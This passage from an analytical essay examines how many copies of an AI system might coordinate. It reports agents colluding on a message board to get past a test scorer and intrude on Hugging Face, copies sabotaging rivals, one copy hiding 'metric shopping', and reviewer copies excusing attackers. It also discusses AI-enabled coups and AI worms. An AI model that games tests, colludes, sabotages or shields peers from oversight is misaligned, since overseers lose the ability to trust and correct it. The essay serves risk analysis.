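Some agents did more for the others than this would suggest. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts at the test but would help the rest learn about the scorer. Nothing reported so far comes closer to the self-sacrifice that Shulman described, although many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were short of time or thought that the scorer would fail them anyway. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." Another agent prepared a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before handing in its work, because the danger to its own result outweighed the benefit.

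But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Agents routinely shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and explicit trades were rare. A small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, but METR did not notice any that urged others to do the broadly useful work instead, or that tried to get agents with different tasks to work on theirs. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Sceptics might add that the apparent loyalty may be "statistical mimicry of human social behavior", an explanation some offered for an earlier study of AI agents covered in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters more for predicting what agents will do, because agents that mimic a loyal team could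 mimic a feud if the situation resembled one.

The agents were fairly well organised, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They adopted conventions for claiming work, pausing it and vetoing plans, but these often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a proposal before going ahead, and agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or confused one another's identities. By 13 July they had still not found a general way past the scorer.

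This conspiracy apparently did not leak from within. If each of the 700 had independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of complete silence would have been about 1 in 1,100. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. However, at least one recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

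The 700 were not a random sample of copies, though. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the board's users were at most 6 per cent of the agents OpenAI launched, and many had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that such agents may have been easier to influence because the group's plans helped to justify what they were already doing. So the incident is good evidence that copies can organise once they have met and share a purpose, but much weaker evidence about what the other 94 per cent or more would have done.

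### The quarrel at Anthropic

In the study that Anthropic published on 13 August, researchers gave three copies of one model the job of rewriting the same program, but told each copy to use a different programming language and did not tell it about the others. Every model they tested quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing it on purpose, and the copies began to sabotage one another's work.

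The researchers ran this 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one copy locking the others out or with no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, although in some of these one copy first won by force and then reversed what it had done. In several runs the Mythos copies agreed to a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the job their users gave them. One copy, however, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

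The two settings differed in several ways, and the most important was probably whether the copies' aims were compatible. At OpenAI, a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent, and each could have used it without hurting the others, while at Anthropic only one language could win.

The copies also met in different ways. OpenAI's agents found a board full of requests and offers of help, which they could ignore and carry on working. Anthropic's copies discovered one another through damage to their own work, and a copy could not withdraw without failing its task. The models and their training differed too, so comparing the two companies cannot isolate a single cause.

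In the Anthropic study, the three copies in a run always had identical weights and incompatible jobs, yet the share of runs with a truce ranged from a minority to 98 per cent, depending on the model. Identical weights are therefore not enough to produce a truce. Truces came when the copies worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, which some models did much more readily than others.

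Copies with selfish aims can also cooperate very well when it benefits each of them. The same researchers had three to eight agents play competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Undercutting a rival resembles defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but here the agents avoided it. Human companies collude for the same reason and by the same means, so this behaviour is not peculiar to copies, though the agents began colluding strikingly quickly.

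### Teams that want the same result

Most multi-agent systems assign several copies roles such as programmer and tester and have them produce one piece of work. The copies often fail, even though their roles give them no obvious reason to conflict.

Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), examined seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 ways they failed. Some failures came from system design, such as unclear roles, and others from poor checking of the finished work. Others came from how the agents interacted, for example when one withheld information that another needed or ignored information it had received. A larger model would not necessarily fix these problems.

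A later paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested when a team is worth having by comparing single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team under a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

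In a similar result from Anthropic, 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws in open-source software, or about 10 per million tokens processed. Agents that worked separately found about 3 per million. About half of the flaws the forum group found were outside the code that the separate agents had to search, and within that code the two methods performed about equally. But the two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so the methods complemented each other.

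The agents did much worse when they had to build something together. The researchers asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a computer game in 12 hours. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes was accepted into the shared program, with a steep decline for the two oldest models. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on one another's code and still got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

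In another test from Anthropic, every agent had the goal of finding the right answer. The researchers divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the shared facts favoured the wrong option, while the facts given to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. As also happens in human committees, the agents either did not mention the facts that only they had or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

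Coordination between copies therefore depends on circumstances. It becomes likely when the copies have compatible aims, know about one another and can communicate, and when helping requires little sacrifice. Newer models seem better at coordinating, so past failures are an unreliable guide. But a plot against a developer would be one of the harder cases, because it would involve copies with different tasks, many steps that depend on one another, and large risks for whichever copy moved first. The agents at OpenAI did not solve a much easier problem in the five days that METR studied.

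### Shared flaws

Copies can do the same thing without coordinating. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Matching story titles are harmless, but in another experiment, agents that shared a limited computer system all tried to get their jobs accepted by asking repeatedly, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

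Shared errors also reduce what numbers can contribute. Suppose n copies each estimate some quantity, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With a million copies and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about 10. By coincidence that is Kokotajlo's number, and in this narrow sense a million copies can indeed amount to ten minds. Another million would add almost nothing. This limit comes on top of the diminishing returns that any large group of researchers faces.

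The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared an error of this kind. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check their methods. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up that check, and the agents had an answer that would have passed within hours of the board's first message. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. A group of people might have made the same mistake, but one of them would probably have tried submitting the answer.

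Shared flaws also help defenders, because a defence that stops one copy may stop many others. But copies with different notes and instructions will not all respond alike, and a mixed population may contain a model that the defence does not affect. Tests of single copies can also miss behaviour that appears only in groups. For example, an agent that never found the message board might have failed its test and done nothing worse.

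The same similarity weakens any safeguard that uses one copy to check another. METR's staff had only six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. When they asked another copy to look again, that copy suggested the first had perhaps exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

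METR saw no specific sign that the reviewing copies had lied, but could not rule it out. Even without colluding, the reviewers could have been unreliable if they found the attackers' reasoning natural, which copies of the same model are more likely to do than any other reviewer. A developer can reduce this risk by using a different model as the reviewer, preferably one from another company, and by having people read a sample of the transcripts.

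## Companies and states as earlier agents larger than any person

An AI system that never ages and works through a million copies seems more like a company or a state than like a person. Companies and states outlive their members, act through huge numbers of people and often pursue aims that no individual chose. States have killed tens of millions of people, and the East India Company conquered much of India with its own army. Copying may just add another large, long-lived agent to a world that already has many, in which case the danger from AI would differ from older dangers only in degree.

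### Runciman's artificial agents

In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, argues that states and corporations are superhuman machines that people have been building for centuries. The modern state dates from the seventeenth century and the modern corporation from the eighteenth and nineteenth. Both helped to make people far richer and longer-lived, and both could destroy everyone through war or environmental ruin. Runciman calls the change they brought the First Singularity, after the futurists' term for a moment when machines transform human life. He is wary of saying that states and corporations have minds of their own. His argument requires only that they can act, much as a thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing.

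On this view, even copying has a precedent. Runciman thinks modern states differ from ancient Rome above all in that they can be copied, because the same basic design works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. But only the design gets copied, so a country can adopt another's constitution quickly and still have to find and train its own judges. Runciman adds that many people have thought this kind of copying easier than it is.

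According to the summary in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Runciman likens the state to a general AI and the corporation to a narrow one, and thinks citizens are free and safe only in a "narrow corridor" where states and corporations balance each other. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, Smith concludes from it that states and corporations are our best means of restraining AI, though both currently use AI in ways that reduce people's freedom.

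*What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company's ability to think grows roughly in line with its staff, as an AI system's may grow with its chips, and that the main difference is probably one of quantity. Replies to the post suggest three other differences: states and companies rely on people and so have no incentive to get rid of them, they are full of factions that fail to coordinate, and rival states and companies hold them in check.

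### Lifespan, unity, speed and growth

Long life is the trait that least distinguishes AI from institutions. The Catholic Church has lasted two thousand years, and no institution has a fixed lifespan, though Runciman expects all of them to die eventually. A bigger difference is that a developer can use a backup of a model and its notes to restart it as it was on an earlier date. Nobody can do this with a failed company, because its employees scatter and take most of their knowledge of the work with them.

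The reply about factions overstates the difference. Anthropic's agents had identical weights and still sabotaged one another when their instructions conflicted, and much of management is giving employees compatible instructions. Copies are easier to manage in one respect, because their competing interests come mostly from instructions and notes that the operator can change, while a manager can't remove an employee's family, pension or possible job offers elsewhere.

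Large organisations take months over decisions that copies of an AI system could discuss in minutes. But companies already own machines that act faster than their managers. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the firm soon had to sell itself to a competitor. AI extends that speed from a few narrow tasks to general work. An institution is still only as fast as its slowest necessary step. If a person must approve what a thousand copies do, the copies have to wait, which gives every competing firm a reason to stop requiring that approval.

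Growth is harder to judge. A new copy starts in seconds if spare chips are available, while a new employee takes months to hire and train. Once those chips are full, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the hardware. Between 1939 and 1945 the US Army grew from about 190,000 soldiers to more than 8 million, doubling about every 13 months. OpenAI's compute has recently doubled about every six months. Over several years, a company's copies may therefore double about twice as often as an army in a world war, which is fast but not unheard of. The difference is much greater over an afternoon, because an operator might move a large amount of hardware from training to running copies.

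On all four features the sceptic has a good case. The reply about reliance on people is harder to answer.

### People who can refuse

Every state and company so far has needed people to do its work, and people can refuse, leak, strike or change sides. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and put a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp in charge of Germany. Officials ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off trains, gas and electricity. He gave up after four days, although his soldiers still held the city.

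Institutions also need people outside their own staff. A company needs customers who can pay, and a government needs taxpayers and recruits, so both lose something when the population is sick, starving or dead.

This protection has often been weak. Governments have rarely had trouble finding people to carry out atrocities, and a state's general need for people does little to protect a group its leaders despise. After invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany let some two million Soviet prisoners of war die within about eight months, even though its economy was short of workers. A sceptic could therefore argue that losing this protection would matter little.

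I think that goes too far. Rulers' dependence on people limited what they could do without support, even if it did not make them kind, and most autocrats lost power because they lost that support. Runciman, who has done most to develop the analogy, accepts that states and corporations have not yet escaped their "human origins and make-up". He worries that thinking machines may change this, and he expects the analogy to fail at this point.

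### Coups without soldiers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a leader could use AI systems to avoid depending on people. They assume the systems can control robots and outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They see three ways in which such systems would make a coup easier.

A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey him. In one scenario, the armed forces buy robot soldiers during an international crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey it.

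A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems might tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor, and eventually the army would buy one of the descendants. Copying makes this much worse than a human conspiracy, because copies of one compromised model can make up an entire workforce.

The third possibility is that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person, if the copies used computation as efficiently as the brain. This is optimistic but not absurd. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computation each copy needs, OpenAI could have run about 7 million copies at the end of 2025. To reach a billion, its compute would have to keep doubling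 every six months until the middle of 2029, or until early 2031 if each copy needed ten times as much computation.

All of these routes are possible even if the copies stay in their owner's data centre and do exactly what the owner tells them.

Obedient machines would also make a ruler less dependent on human supporters. In selectorate theory, a ruler has to keep rewarding supporters so that they do not join a challenger. A robot guard that does not respond to a challenger's offers needs only electricity and maintenance. Forethought adds that the ruler could later replace the people who helped him take over.

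Using one model for many soldiers also changes the pattern of refusal. Suppose 1,000 human soldiers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order. The number who refuse will almost always be close to 100. If one model with the same chance of refusing controls 1,000 robots, and they all decide alike, there is a 90 per cent chance that none refuse and a 10 per cent chance that all do. The average level of obedience is the same, but only the human force reliably contains dissenters. Real soldiers don't decide independently either, because they watch one another, and coups often succeed by convincing everyone that the outcome is already certain.

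Forethought therefore recommends buying military AI from several independent developers. If five models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 41 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 97 per cent. One refusal may not be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

The most obvious of several good objections to this scenario is that software cannot occupy a parliament building. The purely military routes need robots that can do a soldier's job, and Forethought accepts that the necessary abilities are far beyond those of today's systems. The other routes are less demanding. For example, a president could use loyal AI systems to watch opponents and apply the law selectively against them without deploying soldiers.

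A ruler who replaces his guards with AI systems also becomes dependent on whoever trains, repairs and powers those systems. If those are people, they can refuse too, so he has to automate a long chain of suppliers before he no longer needs human help. If the AI systems are less loyal than he thinks, he has given them control of his army. Forethought grants that such a coup might succeed only until the systems took power for themselves, which would do little to spare the ruler's subjects.

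A more hopeful objection is that developers could make AI soldiers better than people at refusing unlawful orders, perhaps by training every copy to refuse however frightening the officer is. Forethought wants developers to do this, and wants command arrangements in which no one person controls enough machines for a coup. But in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is lawful, and a leader with capable AI advisers could prepare a persuasive legal argument. He might also order developers to remove the rule against obeying unlawful orders. Forethought hopes that other powerful people would resist, since none of them can be sure of ending up in charge.

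Rivals are a further check, as the forum reply pointed out. A company or government cannot simply take over if others have equally capable AI. Forethought is therefore most worried about a single project getting far ahead, and advises against merging the leading projects into one unless other risks make it necessary.

### Losing influence without a revolt

People could lose the same leverage without anyone planning a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. People do this deliberately, through votes, boycotts and strikes, and also without trying, because economies and governments cannot run without human work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suspect that the second way matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

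In this account, each step makes sense to the people who take it. A firm replaces employees with AI because a human expert takes years to train, while an operator can duplicate an AI for the price of the computation. Competitors have to follow. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies, so governments have less reason to keep citizens educated, healthy and content. Machines replace the police and soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd, and surveillance makes it harder for a crowd to gather.

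This could happen even while people get richer. Suppose a country's output is 100, wages make up 60 of it (about the share in the United States for over a century), and the government taxes all income at the same rate. Taxes on wages then provide 60 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose AI raises output to 1,000 while the wage share falls to 10 per cent. Workers earn 100 in total, two-thirds more than before, but their taxes provide only a tenth of the revenue. A general strike that would once have bankrupted the government would now be an inconvenience. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities.

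The best historical evidence that a government treats its citizens better when it depends on them comes from states funded by oil. Governments that need little tax from their citizens tend to be less answerable to them, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. South Korea and Taiwan show the opposite pattern. Their autocratic governments needed skilled workers and invested in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. These cases don't establish how large the effect is. Norway has enormous oil revenues, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they come first.

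Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed their influence slipping might still fail to stop it, because the companies that gain from automation would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also argue that using one institution to correct another, for instance by having the government tax AI profits and share them out, would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on payments from a state that no longer depended on them.

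Rich democracies treat pensioners fairly well even though most of them do little paid work, partly because they vote in large numbers. So deliberate control can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners have children and grandchildren who work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and a government that abused the old would face their opposition. No country has yet run a democracy in which almost nobody's labour is needed.

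It is also unclear who would want the goods that such an economy produces, since machines have no use for things like coffee. As long as people own the companies, their wishes should still count. But Kulveit and colleagues expect owners to hand over more and more decisions, because those who insist on reviewing everything will be too slow. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to new entrepreneurs. The example only partly supports their view, since the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to machines.

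The early steps of the argument seem much more secure than the last one, in which humanity may die out. Copying makes substitutes for workers cheap and plentiful, but any other cheap substitute would have the same effect. The argument does not depend on the copies sharing an aim or wanting power.

### Voting, benefits and blame

Many rules count people, and they work because people are separate from one another and slow to produce. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if human beings could duplicate themselves at will, countries would soon change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One solution would be for a person to share a single vote with any copies. Someone who made 999 copies would gain nothing, because they and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote. If people could produce babies every few minutes, governments might similarly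 require a deposit to cover each child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits.

Welfare payments have the same problem. Suppose a fund pays $1,000 a month to each of 300 million people, and a million digital minds with an equal claim begin to double every month. After ten months there are about a billion digital minds, and an equal share has fallen to about $227. A person could not live well on that, though a digital mind with low running costs might. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper confuses the claim that one digital mind could benefit more from resources than one person with the claim that digital minds could outnumber people. Only the second claim matters for voting and equal payments.

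These problems arise only if AI systems can vote or claim benefits, which no country allows. Limiting both to human citizens would prevent them. But Shulman and Bostrom note that this rule might be unjust if some digital minds deserved the same consideration as people, and they warn that past societies defended the oppression of other groups in much the same terms. They also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that would support protections for humans, though they recognise that choosing voters' opinions in advance raises its own ethical problem.

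Counting comments fails sooner where nobody checks identities, and this happened even before large language models could write well. In 2017 an American regulator invited comments on its internet rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted over 7 million of them with simple software. Copies of an AI system can write more varied and convincing comments, but the remedy is still to check who is sending them.

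Legal blame is harder to assign when an AI system can copy itself. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the systems no longer exist, and no one can say which of them decided to use that connection or how many separate agents there were.

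They argue that the law needs two kinds of identification. One ties every action to a human being who can be held responsible. The other picks out AI agents with stable aims, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm and gives it a reason to behave differently. Counting files of model weights would not identify these agents, because copies of one model may have conflicting aims and copies of different models may work as a team.

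One proposed solution adapts a much older kind of artificial agent, the company. A human would own an "A-corp", and AI systems would run it. It could hold money and compute, sign contracts and be sued, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. Since AI systems need compute to achieve almost anything, those in charge of an A-corp would share the certificate only with systems they trusted to pursue the same aims. A-corps that trusted the wrong systems would go bankrupt. A court could also take away an A-corp's compute, whereas it cannot usefully imprison a copy of an AI system.

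The first half of this proposal looks practical because banks already have to identify their customers. The second half relies on the untested assumption that competition would sort AI systems into groups with consistent aims. A-corps might also be nearly as easy to multiply as copies. An owner could register a thousand A-corps, put little money in each, and let the guilty ones fail, as people already do with shell companies. Minimum capital requirements or personal liability for owners would help. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss making A-corps compulsory, but copies on stolen hardware would ignore the requirement.

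### The three tests

By the mechanism test, most of what people find frightening about a population of copies is not new. States and companies are already long-lived and enormous, with aims that no member chose. An institution that needs no people would be new, because nobody could have built one by hiring more clerks, each of whom can refuse. But this holds only if AI systems and robots become able to do nearly all the work.

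The defence test gives mixed results. Identity checks and a rule that only humans count would protect elections and benefits, so those safeguards need strengthening. Liability needs larger changes, but there would still be something to fine or confiscate. Strikes, leaks and mutinies depend on human staff, so they can't be strengthened once no people work in an institution. Training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders might replace this safeguard, but it would be a different one, since it depends on whoever controls the training.

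The history of states and companies shows that large agents can do immense harm even while they depend on people. No institution has ever existed without that dependence, so we can't infer from history the most harm one could do. How soon this gap matters depends on how far automation goes in armies, police forces and civil services, where people still do most of the work.

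## Computer worms and other technologies that spread or destroy on a large scale

Software that copies itself existed decades before the AI systems that might do so. It has brought down networks and caused billions of dollars of damage, but it has never come close to destroying a country, let alone humanity. Sceptics argue that patches, filters and arrests have contained every outbreak so far, and that more of the same measures would contain an AI system that spreads by itself.

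### Four outbreaks

The first programs called worms were useful tools that researchers at Xerox built around 1980 to move between the computers on a network and share out work. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run independently and "propagate a fully working version of itself to other machines".

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm written by graduate student Robert Tappan Morris began spreading among the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. It reinfected the same machines until many were too overloaded to work. By five the next morning a group at Berkeley had published temporary countermeasures, and by nine that evening it had posted fixes for all the flaws the worm used. Some sites had disconnected themselves for safety, which delayed the instructions for removing the worm. The FBI's retrospective *The Morris Worm* puts the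 number of infected computers at about 6,000. The programmer Paul Graham, who was there, later recalled that somebody had guessed that the worm infected a tenth of the internet.

The Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, infected computers running Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red, a 2001 worm. Slammer reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. It had no instructions to do harm, but its traffic clogged networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists the effects as including cancelled flights, failed cash machines and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Many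 sites began to filter the traffic within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected. Restarting a machine removed the worm, and a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier prevented infection.

The Mirai malware spread in 2016 to cameras, home routers and similar devices. Its operators used the infected devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that nobody else can reach it. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that an attack on the hosting company OVH exceeded one terabit per second, a record at the time. Another attack, aimed at Sony's PlayStation Network, also hit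 Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. According to Engadget, this cut many users off from Amazon, PayPal and Twitter, and Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but its code was already public and other people kept producing variants. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, a study based on more than four years of data, describes those variants as "still among the dominant families".

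The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) attributes more than 25,000 attack commands to Kimwolf, the botnet of more than two million devices. Some attacks by Kimwolf and three other botnets reached about 30 terabits per second, thirty times Mirai's record. Some victims reported losing tens of thousands of dollars, and some received demands for money.

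The Kimwolf botnet proved hard to stop. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that takedowns disrupted it twice in December 2025 and that its developers then gave it several backup ways of finding its control servers. After one takedown it grew from almost nothing to two million devices within a couple of days, according to Krebs on Security. The company whose network the operators had been abusing then fixed the weakness. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the botnet's servers and the people behind it. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running it (Krebs on Security, 2026).

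Defenders did not outpace the spread in any of these cases. The Morris worm had reached thousands of computers before anyone published a remedy, Slammer ran out of machines to infect, and Mirai's descendants never went away. History therefore supports a weaker claim than the sceptic's: the harm has been bearable, and repairs have usually caught up. That holds even for NotPetya, the 2017 malware that the White House blamed for more than $10 billion of damage.

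### The arithmetic of an outbreak

A simple model from epidemiology helps to explain why some worms spread and others die out. It adds a term for clean-up to the logistic equation used earlier for copies on limited hardware. If N machines are vulnerable and I of them are infected, then

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

β is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were still clean. γ is the rate at which people clean infected machines, and 1/γ is the average number of days that an infection lasts.

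At the start the number of infections grows at a rate of β − γ. The outbreak therefore grows only if β is greater than γ, which means that the average infected machine infects more than one other before somebody cleans it. Infections level off at

I = N(1 − γ/β)

Suppose there are 100,000 vulnerable machines, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.25. Each infected machine infects another every two days and stays infected for four days, so it infects two others. The outbreak doubles about every 2.8 days at first and levels off at 50,000 machines. If people cleaned machines twice as fast, the outbreak would not grow.

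The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, which implies that β, the rate at which each infected machine infected others, was about 0.08 per second. To stop the worm by cleaning machines, people would have had to clean each one within about 12 seconds of infection, on average. At that rate of spread, with no cleaning, Slammer should have reached 90 per cent of 75,000 machines in under three minutes. It took up to ten minutes because it clogged the networks it spread through.

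The model assumes that all machines are equally easy to reach, that a cleaned machine is no safer than before, and that new infections come from infected machines. The last assumption no longer holds for Kimwolf. Unit 42 found that by early 2026 Kimwolf's developers had removed the parts that let it spread. Separate programs now install it, so that version isn't a worm by Spafford's definition.

### An experiment on clean-up

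Defenders have the most direct influence over γ, and one good experiment has measured how much they can raise it. La Nouvelle Tribune's clean-up figures for Mirai, 92 per cent with quarantine and 74 per cent without notification, come from that experiment.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European internet provider to randomly divide customers with Mirai infections into three groups. The provider gave 40 of them advice about the infection and quarantined them, so they could reach only 41 approved websites until they filled in a form or asked for help. It emailed the same advice to 40 others and told the remaining 43 nothing for two weeks.

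| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| None | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

An email alone made no detectable difference, so describing the comparison group as customers "without notification" is slightly misleading. For notification to work, the provider apparently also had to cut off most of the customers' internet access.

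The gap between 92 and 74 per cent comes from two small groups, about 37 of 40 customers against 32 of 43. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 3 to 33 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size remains uncertain.

The median times imply values for γ of about 0.64 a day with quarantine and 0.25 without. In the earlier example, where β is 0.5, quarantine would make the outbreak die out, while no action would leave half of the machines infected. But clean-up slowed after the first few days. About three of the 40 infections lasted two weeks, whereas only about one in 8,000 would have done so if γ had stayed at 0.64. A few lasting infections may be enough to restart an outbreak.

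Most infections disappeared even when nobody did anything about them, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for why the infections rarely came back. In laboratory tests, a cleaned device was reinfected within minutes, but of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only five had another infection in the next five months. Many of the customers had even tried the wrong remedy, such as running antivirus software on a PC when the infected device was something else.

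Quarantine is not used more widely because the provider pays for it and for handling calls from annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to whoever the botnet would have attacked. The slides for Noroozian's talk *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* summarise the position as "Quarantining works but is costly".

### How AI would change the numbers

AI could increase the number of devices that a worm can infect. An ordinary worm can infect only the kinds of device its author prepared it for, but an AI agent might work out how to run on others.

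An AI worm could also lower γ if, unlike Mirai, it survived a restart. But a model that fills most of a cheap device's memory is likely to make the device slow or unreliable, so the owner may notice and unplug it.

An AI model's large files would lower β. The Slammer worm fit in a single 404-byte packet, and a 100-megabit connection could send more than 30,000 copies a second. Sending a 13-gigabyte model over the same connection takes about 17 minutes, and a small device may then need days to get it running.

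The table doubles or halves each number from the earlier example. The sizes of these changes are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

| Case | β | γ | N | Infections level off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Can run on more kinds of device | 0.5 | 0.25 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Harder to remove | 0.5 | 0.125 | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Large files | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100,000 | 0 |
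| All three changes | 0.25 | 0.125 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

With all three changes, the outbreak doubles every 5.5 days instead of every 2.8, but ends up twice as large. Slow growth helps defenders considerably, because an internet provider can quarantine customers within a day or two, whereas nobody could have cleaned machines within the 12 seconds needed to stop Slammer.

### Bailey and Anthropic on adaptation

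Michael Bailey, a co-author of *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017), expects AI to change the economics of attack and defence more than the attacks themselves. He told Engadget that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device with different chips, although a person had to do some work to prepare it for each new kind. Bailey agrees that AI doing this work would be new, but he doesn't think Anthropic's experiments demonstrated it convincingly. He also expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on most devices and direct it from elsewhere, because copying a whole model onto each one would be impractical.

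Anthropic thinks removing human work matters more than this suggests. Botnets such as Mirai and Kimwolf follow instructions that people wrote in advance, while an AI worm could deal with unfamiliar devices as it encountered them. In a passage that La Nouvelle Tribune quotes, Anthropic concludes that we should make it harder for such programs to spread but also prepare for them to persist.

Bailey and Anthropic disagree more about how much difference cheaper labour makes than about what could happen, and that difference could be important. Suppose it costs $1,000 to adapt a worm to another model of camera, and each infected camera earns the operator 50 cents. The operator profits only if the worm infects more than 2,000 of those cameras. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the operator breaks even at 20 cameras, and thousands of obscure products become worth attacking. Slammer had a similar effect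 in 2003. Moore and colleagues pointed out that such a fast worm could exploit software installed on only 20,000 machines, a number earlier attackers had hardly considered worth the trouble.

Defenders get cheaper labour too, but their repairs help only devices that receive updates.

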